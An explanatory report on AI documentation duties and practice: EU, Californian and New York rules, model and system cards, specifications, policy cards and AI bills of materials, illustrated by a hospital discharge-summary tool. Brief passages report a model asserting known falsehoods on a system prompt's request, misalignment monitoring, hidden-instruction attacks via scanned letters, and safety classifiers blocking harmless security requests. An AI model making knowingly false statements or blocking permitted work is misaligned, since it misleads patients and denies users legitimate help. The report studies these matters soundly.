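Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The code's safety chapter adds monitoring of these models after release, through means such as user feedback, reporting channels and access for independent evaluators. Each developer also has to give the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable, and revise the report when something materially undermines that explanation.

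The code's deadlines for reporting incidents resemble those in Article 73. A developer has two days to first report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

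All of this information goes to regulators. The hospital is not sent incident reports, and the code gives it no right to read the developer's risk report. A regulator may well act on what it learns, and a deployer may benefit without knowing why. But a deployer that wants to hear about incidents directly should make that a requirement in the contract.

### California, New York and Washington

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

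A covered developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. They may put all this in a system card.

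Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

These duties have little to do with discharge summaries. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its critical incidents are mainly such events, stolen weights and loss of control. A model that causes one medication error in each of 500 hospitals would probably never trigger a report. That is defensible in a law about catastrophes, but it means deployers can't treat the absence of a report as reassurance about ordinary errors.

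Outsiders can't yet judge how well the incident channel works, because the reports are confidential and the Office of Emergency Services won't begin publishing anonymised annual summaries until 2027. For now, the system cards are the act's visible product, and several companies were already publishing them before it passed.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It takes effect in January 2027. Also in December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. The order alone could not undo a state law, which takes Congress or a court.

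The federal government's approach is voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The companies are due to hire auditors a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards on internal controls, which those auditors might check. None of these deadlines covers disclosure to deployers.

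### When a changed system counts as a new one

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to repeat its conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market) if the system undergoes a "substantial modification" after release. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If someone else makes the change, that person becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

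This definition depends on a change's effects, so a provider can tell when to reassess its system only if it is already monitoring it. When the host put a new model behind the hospital's alias, the omission rate rose from 2% to 6%. If the hospital had promised a rate below 4% in its documents, the change would have affected the system's compliance, and there would be a strong case for calling it substantial. With a promise of only "a high level of accuracy", an auditor might have found no effect on compliance. Since nobody was measuring the rate, the hospital would not have known that it had a legal question to answer.

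*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a harder case. A hospital uses an AI system, licensed by twelve institutions, to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model nightly for about a month, adds constraints to treat age groups more fairly, and changes how the system explains its outputs. The hospital's own engineers also modify it without the provider's oversight. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many of the clinicians think it is a different one and want a full reassessment.

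No single night's update looks substantial, and the Act does not specify how to assess the updates together. Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps its function, its list of commitments (on accuracy, fairness, explanation and so on) and its overall level of performance against them. Unless the provider had planned for the new fairness constraints and explanations, they probably made this a different system by that test, even though accuracy had held steady.

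His test makes people state what they are comparing, which would help in a dispute. But it is a conceptual proposal, and he does not claim to have tried it as a compliance procedure. Taken literally, it would count a system as new whether it got better or worse. The overall level is also a single combined score, so better prose could hide an increase in missing medicines.

Ferrario also points out that the Act has no test an auditor could apply to decide whether two systems running at the same time count as the same one. If hospitals in Lyon and Turin use the same product with different settings, it is unclear how far a test report or an incident in Lyon counts as evidence about the system in Turin.

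Other texts use different words for the same idea. For older systems, the Omnibus refers to "significant changes in their designs", while one of its recitals keeps the exemption only as long as the design "remains unchanged", which sounds much stricter. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but doesn't define the phrase. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The company therefore chooses the criterion, but outsiders can read it and complain if the company ignores it.

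The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models do set a numerical threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This threshold is easy to check but is a poor measure of risk. Rewriting one line of the hospital's system prompt could double the omission rate without any training. The host's switch to a new model would not meet the threshold either, since the host trained nothing.

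*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, explains that loosely worded principles let one law cover very different uses and keep up with fast-changing technology. Loose wording is also practical, because providers would delay security fixes if every change restarted the paperwork. But Schnurr adds that flexibility leaves companies uncertain and leads them to apply the same rule inconsistently. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project, though he considers the drawbacks for deployers as well as providers.

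Much like Bisconti and Galisai, he would keep the general principle and leave the details to guidelines or standards for each field. He suggests that a system should normally be at least as accurate as the average person, or as a commonly used non-AI system if that is more accurate. At the hospital, this would mean measuring how often doctors leave out a medicine when they write summaries unaided. If they did so in 5% of summaries, the tool would have met the standard at launch and failed it four months later, and no legislator would have had to choose the threshold. He also wants providers to base the instructions for use on model cards, and to update the instructions for every deployer as reports come in from any deployer.

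Under the Act, changes that the provider planned at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, and the provider must list them in the instructions for use. A provider could state there that it may move to a new model version if the omission rate on a fixed set of cases stays below 4%, and that it will treat any other change as a new system. The hospital's informatics team could adopt the same rule now, whether or not the tool is high-risk, and ask the host to give notice before changing the model version the alias points to.

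## Writing model cards and system cards that a deployer can act on

A deployer can't apply a rule such as "move to a new model version only if the omission rate stays below 4%" unless someone has recorded the test, the cases and the model version used to measure the current rate. Model cards and system cards usually record this information. Deployers read cards to make decisions, so a writer can check each part of a draft by asking which decision it would help with.

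### Uses and test results

The list of intended and excluded uses helps a deployer decide whether to consider the model at all, so it has to rule some uses out. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, lists agentic workflows (in which the model carries out a series of steps itself), complex video reasoning, coding tasks and "enterprise workflows". The last category covers almost everything an organisation does, including drafting discharge summaries.

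A more useful entry would name the task, the setting and the people who will rely on the output, and give a reason for each exclusion. If a developer excludes clinical use because it never tested the model on clinical notes, a hospital group can run the test itself, but a test result will not remove an exclusion that is a term of the contract.

Evaluation results help a deployer choose between models and decide how much testing to do itself. Each score needs to be reported with the model version, the settings, whether safeguards were on, the number of test cases and how the developer chose them, who or what graded the results, and the margin of error. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main tests of harmful requests use conversations that OpenAI picked because its existing models handled them badly, and they run without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. OpenAI warns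 that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Without that explanation, a reader would treat the scores as a forecast of how the model performs in ordinary use and be far too pessimistic.

Scores can also be wrong. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. The card's change log records the correction. A hospital that had used the original figures in a purchasing decision would have had no other easy way to learn of the change.

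### Turning a warning into an instruction

The known failures listed in a card should help a deployer decide which checks to add. In its August card, Google DeepMind warns that the model "may exhibit some of the general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations". This is true of every language model, so it can't help anyone choose one or decide what to check. The same section more usefully reports that the model's knowledge runs to March 2026 in some domains but only to January 2025 in others. A hospital could respond by barring the model from giving prescribing advice from memory, although it would help to know which domains are out of date.

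Now take the hospital group's own card for its discharge tool, and suppose that the first draft contains the sentence "The tool may generate inaccurate content." The informatics team already has the material for something better. It sorts the ten faulty drafts from its test before launch by the length of the patient's record and finds that eight came from the 120 records longer than 20 pages. The other 380 records produced only two. (All these figures are invented, like the earlier ones.) The team can now write:

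> We tested the tool in March on 500 past discharges from all six hospitals, using model version 4.1 and instruction set 7. Doctors compared each draft with the full notes. Ten drafts (2%) left out something important about a medicine. The rate was 6.7% for records over 20 pages and 0.5% for shorter ones. The missed medicine is usually one that the ward stopped early in the stay. Before you sign a summary of a record over 20 pages, you should compare it with the medication chart and confirm every stopped medicine. These figures do not apply to any other model version.

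A doctor can follow this, and a manager can work out how much time it will take. If the group discharges 2,000 patients a month and 24% have long records, doctors will make 480 checks. At three minutes each, that takes 24 hours a month, compared with 100 hours to check every draft. People are also more likely to take a check seriously if it applies only where the risk is high.

With eight failures in 120 records, the true failure rate for long records could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4% to 12.6%. The team chose the 20-page cutoff after seeing where the failures fell, which tends to exaggerate a pattern, so it should confirm the split on a fresh sample before telling doctors that short records are fairly safe.

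The company that trained the model could not have written this statement, since it doesn't know the tool exists. But it could have tested how often the model drops an item from a long document, and whether that happens more often when a later entry cancels an earlier one. If the developer's card had included those two results, the hospital would have known where to look for errors before reading any drafts.

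### Safeguards, origin, contact and date

The entry on safeguards helps a deployer decide what it has to build. For each safeguard, the card should state who runs it and which customers get it. OpenAI, for example, monitors Astra for signs of misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools in the company's external deployment, and it runs classifiers that make it harder to get harmful requests past the model. A hospital that uses a model through a separate host needs to know whether such protections still apply. If the hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, it does not get any safeguard that runs on the developer's servers.

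Safeguards can also block harmless requests. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers will block some, which matters to a hospital whose software team wants help testing its own network.

A model may inherit faults and licence terms from the models used to make it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, describe a "hidden heritage problem". Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or use another model to grade its answers during training. The new model can pick up the older one's behaviour, including what it refuses to do, and cards rarely mention the connection. Suppose the hospital used a second company's model to check the first one's drafts. If both had learned from the same older model, they might well miss the same medicines, and the check would catch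 fewer errors than the hospital expected.

A date helps a deployer decide whether to trust the card today, and a contact gives the deployer someone to ask if the answer is no. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives a researcher's name and email address, while Anthropic directs readers to its support page. A change log is more useful than a date alone because it shows what changed. Two days after releasing its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the label "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. The two products have different safeguards, so anyone who had used those figures needed to know about the correction.

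### What a system card adds

A system card also has to describe everything between the model and the person who relies on it. For the discharge tool, this includes the standing instructions, the rule that selects which notes to send, the host's filters and compression, the doctor's check, and what the wards do when the tool is down. Each entry needs a version and an owner.

The card should report tests of the whole system and, where possible, trace each failure to the component that caused it. Suppose the team reviews the eight failures in long records. In five, the tool had sent the model only the latest 20 pages, so the model didn't receive the note about the stopped medicine. In the other three, the model received the note but left the medicine out. A better model would fix at most three of the eight. Changing how the tool selects notes might fix the other five, and the team can make that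 change on its own. The team would then have to repeat the test and rewrite the warning.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay comparing cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, proposes a good test for a card. An outside reader should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to a mitigation, and finally to an account of the remaining risk. The hospital's statement about long records stops at the mitigation. To account for the remaining risk, the team would have to measure how many omissions doctors still miss when they do the check.

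### What 500 model cards contain

Most published cards fall well short of what a deployer needs. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Hugging Face is the main site for sharing open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). Of the 500 models, 498 (99.6%) had a card of some kind, 425 (85.0%) had an explicit licence, and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields, but only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy.

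The study measured safety content by searching for keywords, which probably makes the cards look better than they are. Its list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes any word that begins with "capabilit", and its list for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability". A card that mentions "strong reasoning capabilities" would count in both categories. These are the two most common categories, with 256 and 288 models respectively, ahead of harmful bias with 183. A keyword search also can't distinguish a sentence that mentions bias from a table of error rates for each group of patients. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, with no test method or observed failures.

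They also found that a model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety keywords its card contained (R² < 0.01). The developer's identity mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of 66,909 models on the same site, found that popular models had longer cards. The median card had 451 words in the top tenth by downloads and 234 in the bottom 80%. If you picked one popular and one unpopular model at random, the popular one would have the longer card only about 65% of the time. This doesn't contradict Chae and colleagues, who looked only at differences among the best-known models. Wu and colleagues also counted all words, whatever the subject, and found more code examples and links in popular cards. A hospital choosing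 among widely used open models shouldn't treat a high download count as a sign that the safety information is there.

In a smaller audit, *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checked ten cards against 43 ethical requirements drawn from guidelines, documentation frameworks and earlier studies. All ten explained the quality of the data, training or results. None explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time, and few covered security or privacy. The sample is small, but earlier studies had singled out half of the cards as good examples, so typical cards are unlikely to do better.

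### A safety card, a standard use policy and a new licence

Chae and colleagues argue that better cards would not be enough for open-weight models. A card can inform people, but it can't forbid anything or assign responsibility. They propose three documents that refer to one another: a safety card, a standard acceptable use policy and a licence written for models.

The last two are needed because a model's licence can conflict with its usage policy. About 61% of the models that Chae and colleagues sampled had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use, modify and redistribute the work. A developer that attaches Apache 2.0 and also publishes a list of forbidden uses is trying to restrict what the licence already permits. Chae and colleagues think the licence would often prevail. US courts have also been reluctant to enforce terms that are behind a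 link and that users never clearly accepted. This conflict can confuse deployers. Most of the Qwen models, which make up nearly a fifth of the sample, have an Apache licence, and Alibaba has a usage policy for them on its website, but neither the cards nor the licences mention the policy.

The safety card starts by listing the base model, any other models that supplied training data or feedback, and how much they contributed. It then records how the developer trained the model to behave safely and what happened when testers made harmful requests directly, through role-play or over several turns. Other fields cover the size of the test set, the grader, the date and anything left untested. The card ends with a warning that the results apply only to this release and that anyone who modifies the model must test it again.

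The proposed use policy is the one Meta wrote for Llama 4. All five use policies in the comparison prohibit illegal uses, harm to others and deception, but they differ on matters such as military use. Stable Diffusion's policy also restricts medical uses, a kind of clause hospitals have to look for. The proposed licence is a revision of Apache 2.0 that includes the use policy as an exhibit. People who redistribute a modified model must state in its card that they changed it, and the licensor can end the licence immediately after a serious breach.

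The licence would tell a deployer which rules it had agreed to, but a hospital whose licence ended would have to stop using the model at once. The licence would also do little about deliberate misuse, since a developer usually can't see what people do with downloaded weights. Chae and colleagues accept this and look to other pressures, such as sites that remove models after repeated misuse. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured whether the three documents together would reduce misuse.

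The safety card suits a company that plans to modify an open model better than it suits the hospital. It gives the model's ancestry priority over test scores, which are optional. Its checklist for medical content includes whether the model adds a disclaimer to any diagnosis and refers people to professionals, but a model could pass these checks and still omit the blood thinner. Chae and colleagues respond to the objection that mandatory disclosures often fail to help consumers. They argue that people who read model cards are more sophisticated. Some are, but a small informatics team may struggle with a form that includes questions about preference training and model merging.

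### How frontier system cards compare

The largest developers publish far more documentation than comes with the typical model on Hugging Face, but their documents serve different purposes. Meta's reports focus on its decision to release a model. In July, Meta found that Muse Spark 1.1 reached the company's "high risk" threshold before mitigation, though not for loss of control, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

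| Developer and model | Main subjects | What makes comparison hard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Catastrophic risks, cyber capabilities, misuse, agents, alignment, welfare, capabilities | Some results are for the model with its extra safeguards and some without; most figures for rivals come from the rivals |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Harmful requests, attacks on safeguards, alignment, cyber capabilities, internal use | Tests, graders and policies change from one card to the next |
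| Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Capabilities and price beside three rivals, with short sections on safety | Content-safety scores appear only as changes from the previous model |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Severe risks before and after safeguards | Risk levels come from Meta's own framework |

Google's card is the shortest of these and has the most convenient table of capabilities, with rival models side by side. Its safety results are much harder to use. On the main test of text responses, the new model was 1.17 percentage points worse than Gemini 3.6 Flash. If Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the rules in 1% of cases, the rate has more than doubled, but if it did so in 20%, the change hardly matters. Google DeepMind doesn't give the older model's rate, and readers can't work it out from earlier cards because the company warns that the results aren't directly comparable. The company reports that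 staff reviewed the failures and found that nearly all were false alarms or not egregious, which is somewhat reassuring, but a deployer can't check this.

The August card also refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for information on the training data, acceptable use policy and further limitations. This avoids repetition and may be reasonable for a small update. But when Google told Fortune in 2025 that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family, an AI governance expert objected that modified versions of a model can behave very differently from the original. A card that refers to an older one should at least state which of the old findings the developer tested again.

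A hospital comparing these models for medical work would find HealthBench results from Anthropic and OpenAI, but no healthcare test in Google's main table. Even scores on the same benchmark can be hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues point out that developers may run it with different tools, subsets of tasks or amounts of reasoning, and that on older benchmarks the best models now score so close to the maximum that small gaps mean little. Some developers have barely started publishing detailed cards. According to Campsie and colleagues, xAI released its first extensive card for any Grok model in August, with Grok 4.6.

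The conclusions in a system card may also apply only to the developer's own product. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* finds the risk acceptable for the model's use within Meta AI, the company's assistant. Another company building on the model would need to ask which of the safeguards behind that finding it would receive.

For now, a deployer with a shortlist is better off testing each model on its own cases than comparing the models' published scores. The hospital already has 500 discharges with known answers. It can use the system cards to choose the shortlist and to decide what else to test.

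### Model specifications

To decide whether a particular output is a fault, a deployer needs to know what the developer wanted the model to do, as well as what it did in tests. Several developers now describe the behavior they want in a published model specification. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. An acceptable use policy, by contrast, contains rules for the people who use the model. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues found little independent advice on writing model specifications, so in November 2026 they published *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, which gives guidance and lists eight open problems.

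A deployer can use a specification to judge a model once somebody has tested the model against it. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should treat teenagers, and OpenAI's safety policies turn those principles into narrower rules. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports how well the model followed those rules in six areas, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. A school using the model could run similar cases on its own system and check whether the model behaves the same way there.

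The hospital might need a specification for a less obvious reason. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to go along with a system prompt that asked it to assert something it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. Suppose the informatics team's instructions end every summary with "The patient understood the plan." The model may write this about a patient who was too confused to understand anything. If the specification requires the model to object, the hospital has found a fault that it should report to the developer. If the specification lets customers dictate such sentences, the hospital has to fix its own instructions. (It should fix them in any case.)

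A published specification describes intended behaviour and gives no error rate. It also covers behaviour in general, so the hospital should write its own page of rules for the discharge tool. One rule might be that when two notes conflict about a medicine, the draft must mention the conflict and leave the choice to the doctor. Reviewers could then mark each draft against the same rules every month, which is easier than judging whether it seems good.

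### Length and layers

Long cards are useful because a one-page summary has no room for the conditions that make a score meaningful, and outside experts need a description of the developer's tests to find mistakes in them. But the average frontier system card takes about two hours to read, and a doctor on a ward has perhaps a minute to read one.

Many developers therefore publish a short summary as well as the full card. OpenAI opens the Astra card with seven numbered points, which it also published separately as a *Safety Overview*. Anthropic's September card begins with a four-page summary, which includes a finding that the hospital could use. When asked factual questions without any documents, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. A tool built on Mythos 5.1 should probably have a firm instruction to leave a gap where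 the notes lack the information. Outsiders also make short versions. Free Systems' *Model Cards* condenses 28 frontier cards into trading cards, each with a few scores and a short description.

A developer's choice of what to put in the short layer may not suit the deployer. Of OpenAI's seven points, the most relevant to the discharge tool is about resistance to hidden instructions, which could arrive in a scanned referral letter. The trading card for Astra leads with results in mathematics and unfamiliar games. Both are reasonable summaries, but no single short version will serve a hospital, a regulator and a security researcher equally well. A developer could write one page for each main group of readers and link every statement to the test behind it. Experiments with readers could then show which version leads to better decisions.

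The hospital group needs only two layers. Doctors get the paragraph about long records, preferably on the screen where they sign the summary. The informatics team keeps the test method, the ten failed drafts and the list of components. Both layers should carry the same version number, because somebody is likely to update the full card after the next test and forget to update the paragraph that doctors read.

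## Documentation that software can read, generate and check

The hospital group could keep the doctors' paragraph and the full card consistent by storing the facts once, in a record with fixed fields, and having a program generate both from it. A program would have difficulty extracting the facts from ordinary prose. To find the omission rate in a paragraph, it has to work out which number is the rate, which version the rate belongs to, and whether a later sentence qualifies it.

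Prose documentation also goes out of date, because text in a PDF isn't linked to the system it describes. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed the documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They observe that major updates to a model rarely lead to updates in its documentation. The cards were also hard to compare because they used 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and licence information under eight. Mamirov and colleagues want developers to agree on 20 to 30 core fields and publish them as JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with a value.

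Suppose the hospital's record has one field for the model version in use and another for the version the team tested. A program can compare the two every night and email the informatics team when they differ. It can also list every change since last month or show three suppliers' records side by side. The alert works only if the first field holds the version that is actually running, and the hospital depends on the host for that information.

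### Living records of hazards and fixes

In September 2025, Sidhpurwala and colleagues proposed the Hazard-Aware System Card, which changes along with the system it describes. It has three essential parts: a blueprint of the components and their versions, a log of hazards and the safeguards against each, and a record of the security and safety problems that the current version fixes. Each hazard gets an identifier such as ASH-2025-0142, modelled on the CVE numbers that security teams use for software vulnerabilities.

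The worked example is a public health chatbot. Users discover that it can give dangerous medical advice when asked about celebrity wellness trends. The safety team gives the problem a number, and engineers adjust a filter and the system prompt. The company then publishes version 1.3 of the card, with an entry identifying the hazard and the parts that changed. A customer's software could read the new entry the same day.

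However, the entry doesn't include how often the trick worked before and after the fix, and it links to an internal incident report that customers presumably can't open, so they would learn that the company had acted but not whether the fix had helped. Another weakness is that no central body assigns the identifiers. Each company would assign its own, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit could cause overlaps and confusion, though they still think this is better than having no identifiers.

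Engineers may resent keeping documentation up to date, so the proposal is to automate it. Whenever a team builds a new version, a script collects the model version, test results, filter settings and open hazards from the systems that already hold them. The script checks the result against a fixed list of fields, signs it, and produces a web page for people and a file that software can read. The company can set a "release gate" that blocks a launch if, for example, a hazard has no mitigation status. To avoid helping attackers, the public card would describe hazards in general terms and leave out the exact prompts and filter thresholds.

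Sidhpurwala and colleagues have published demonstration code but no results from using it. Copying values straight from the build should prevent typing errors and forgotten updates, but the hazard log will still contain only the hazards that somebody has found.

### Policy cards

A month later, Mavračić (2025) argued in *Policy Cards* that existing cards describe how a system was built and tested but don't set out what it may do in a particular workplace. His policy card is a file of rules for one deployed system. Each rule gives the actor, the action, the object, a condition, and one of three effects: allow, deny, or require escalation to a person. Other sections cover what the system must log, how often someone reviews the logs, and which failures trigger an immediate review.

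An invented entry for the discharge tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "AR-DISCHARGE-LONG-RECORD",
  "subject": "discharge_tool",
  "action": "send_summary",
  "resource": "discharge_summary",
  "condition": "record_pages > 20 AND chart_checked == false",
  "effect": "deny",
  "evidence_required": ["record_pages", "chart_checked", "model_version"]
}
```

Under this rule, the tool may not send the summary of a record longer than 20 pages until a doctor has ticked a box to confirm the comparison with the medication chart.

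Mavračić divides the checking into three stages: declare, do and audit. Before launch, a validator checks that the entry has every required field, that the effect is one of the three permitted words, and that the tool's logs include the three pieces of evidence. If the team had again forgotten to log the model version, this check would stop the launch.

A gateway tests the condition each time the tool tries to send a summary. If a doctor signs the summary of a 34-page record without ticking the box, the gateway holds the summary and logs the attempt, because records over 20 pages require the check. At the end of the month, an audit program searches the log of about 480 long records for any summaries that went out unchecked.

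The audit should find none. But the program can't check whether the doctors looked at the chart before they ticked the box, so they could miss every stopped medicine and still leave a perfect log.

A card can also pass validation when its rules contradict each other or leave some cases uncovered. Mavračić gives an example card for an assistant that sorts patients by urgency. One rule lets the assistant suggest a category if the risk score is below 0.6, its confidence is at least 0.8, the vital signs are present and there is no red flag. Another requires escalation if confidence is below 0.8, vital signs are missing, there is a red flag, or the patient is 65 or over with chest pain. A 70-year-old with chest pain and a low risk score can satisfy both rules, while a 50-year-old with a risk score of 0.9 and no red flag can satisfy neither. The paper includes only some of the card's rules, so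 others may settle these cases, but none of the validator checks Mavračić describes would catch a contradiction or a gap. Mavračić suggests translating the cards into policy languages that support formal verification, which might catch these faults.

He also wants AI agents to read their own cards and follow them. This is a weaker safeguard than a gateway, because an agent may not follow the rules it reads. The paper illustrates the design with cards for banking, triage and defence, but reports no trial in a working organisation.

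### Bills of materials

When someone discovers a flaw in a piece of software, companies need to know which of their products use that software. Many keep a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components in a format that programs can search. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of a version for AI. It has seven groups of fields, covering the list itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance indicators. These fields add to the ordinary software list. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners updated the minimum contents of that list in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

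The AI list would help with the "hidden heritage" problem, because the model's description should include the models that its developer used to train it. The list also has a field for a hash, a short string computed from the model file that changes if the file changes. Without access to the file, the hospital group can't compute a hash, and the guidance is to enter "unknown". The performance indicators cover measures such as uptime and speed, so the omission rate has no field of its own.

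The guidance is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests it could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act. The working group warns that a list is not enough to improve security unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that generates the list inside the software engineers already use to train and release models, so that the list stays up to date.

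Generating these lists is easier than filling them with useful information. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an open-source generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Every list had all the required fields, which earned it 20 points out of 100, but a generator can fill in these fields, such as a serial number and a format version, without any information about the model. The average total score was 54. On average, the lists had only 19.5% of the model-card information, such as limitations and safety risks. Nearly every list had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions, or about one in 460, contained more than placeholder text.

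The generator may have caused some of the blanks. The field for compliance with standards was empty in all 97,940 lists, which suggests that the tool never read from the right place. Erfan and colleagues measured only what ended up in the lists, and a developer may have included more in its prose documentation. The researchers argue that the lists are useful partly because they expose such gaps, so that publishers can fill them.

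### Cards that language models write

A language model can fill in blank fields in a model card in seconds. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tested two ways of doing this on 48 popular models with long, detailed cards.

The first tool reorganises an existing card by giving a language model the card and a standard template, with instructions to move the text without adding anything. Toma and colleagues tested it by breaking each original card into a checklist of single facts and marking which ones the new card kept. The median card kept 93.8% of its facts, and the worst kept 47.9%. About 10% of subsections contained something invented or misread. In 15 of the 48 cards, the errors were in the list of intended users, where the model tended to add groups such as businesses and educators that the developer had never mentioned. A deployer would read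 these additions as the developer's own statement. Toma and colleagues argue that the errors cluster in a few sections, so a person can check those and leave the rest.

The second tool writes a card from scratch, using a model's files and any research paper about it. It has to cite a source for everything and write "Insufficient information" where it finds nothing. A jury of language models judged 26 of the 48 cards (54%) to be entirely correct, and most of the others had a single faulty subsection. These figures warrant some caution because Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the cards and served as one of the two main jurors, and the researchers did not verify the jury's findings by hand.

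The tool's card for OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper lists 80 frequency channels for the model's sound input and cites the paper, but the model's configuration file lists 128. A program that checked the card only against the paper would have missed the discrepancy.

The tool can add useful information to a card when the developer has published it elsewhere. When Toma and colleagues ran the tool without the papers for the 26 models that had them, it could not explain the choice of training data for any of those models. The tool collects existing information, so it can't supply an omission rate that nobody has measured.

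In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 2,541 models and datasets, each with a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. To make the reference cards, one language model picked out relevant passages, three others wrote drafts, and a larger one merged the drafts and checked them against the sources. Two human experts rated a sample of 100 of these cards. The cards averaged about 4.1 out of 5, against 3.3 for unedited drafts, though one expert consistently gave higher scores than the other.

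Zhang and colleagues then had ten models write the cards from the papers alone. The researchers measured the share of the reference card's fields that each model filled, and had language models score the quality out of 5. For model cards, Gemma-3-27B filled 73% of the fields and scored 3.94 for quality. GPT-5-Mini filled only 22% but scored 4.28. A buyer who compared the two sets of cards by counting blanks would choose the set with the lower quality score. The researchers recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to review.

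A hospital might get more from a tool that starts with the intended use. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) combines a description of a use with a risk from a standard list to form a claim that the risk applies. The program splits this claim into smaller ones, searches the web for evidence, and estimates whether the evidence supports each. The resulting risk card cites sources for and against the claim where the program finds them.

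They tested it on 200 cases based on real incidents and 120 that ChatGPT wrote so that the risk would not apply. It recognised 196 of the 200 real risks but also flagged 33 of the 120 irrelevant ones, for an F1 score of 0.91 (1 means no misses or false alarms). A language model without the search did just as well, at 0.92, but only 18.7% of a sample of 75 of its citations were correct in every detail. The search therefore helps mainly by letting readers check the evidence. Three experts also reviewed 50 of the program's records. The program matched the majority's view 88.4% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed with each other 72% of the time.

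The method does poorly on risks that nobody has written about, because it treats a lack of evidence for a risk as evidence against it. It can also treat successful research as evidence of safety. Given an anonymised description of Zillow's house-price forecaster, it found papers on accurate forecasting and ruled out poor performance as a risk, although Zillow had shut down its home-buying division after inaccurate predictions. Tirupathi and colleagues present the cards as a supplement to expert judgment and leave the final decision to people.

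### Automatic scoring of published cards

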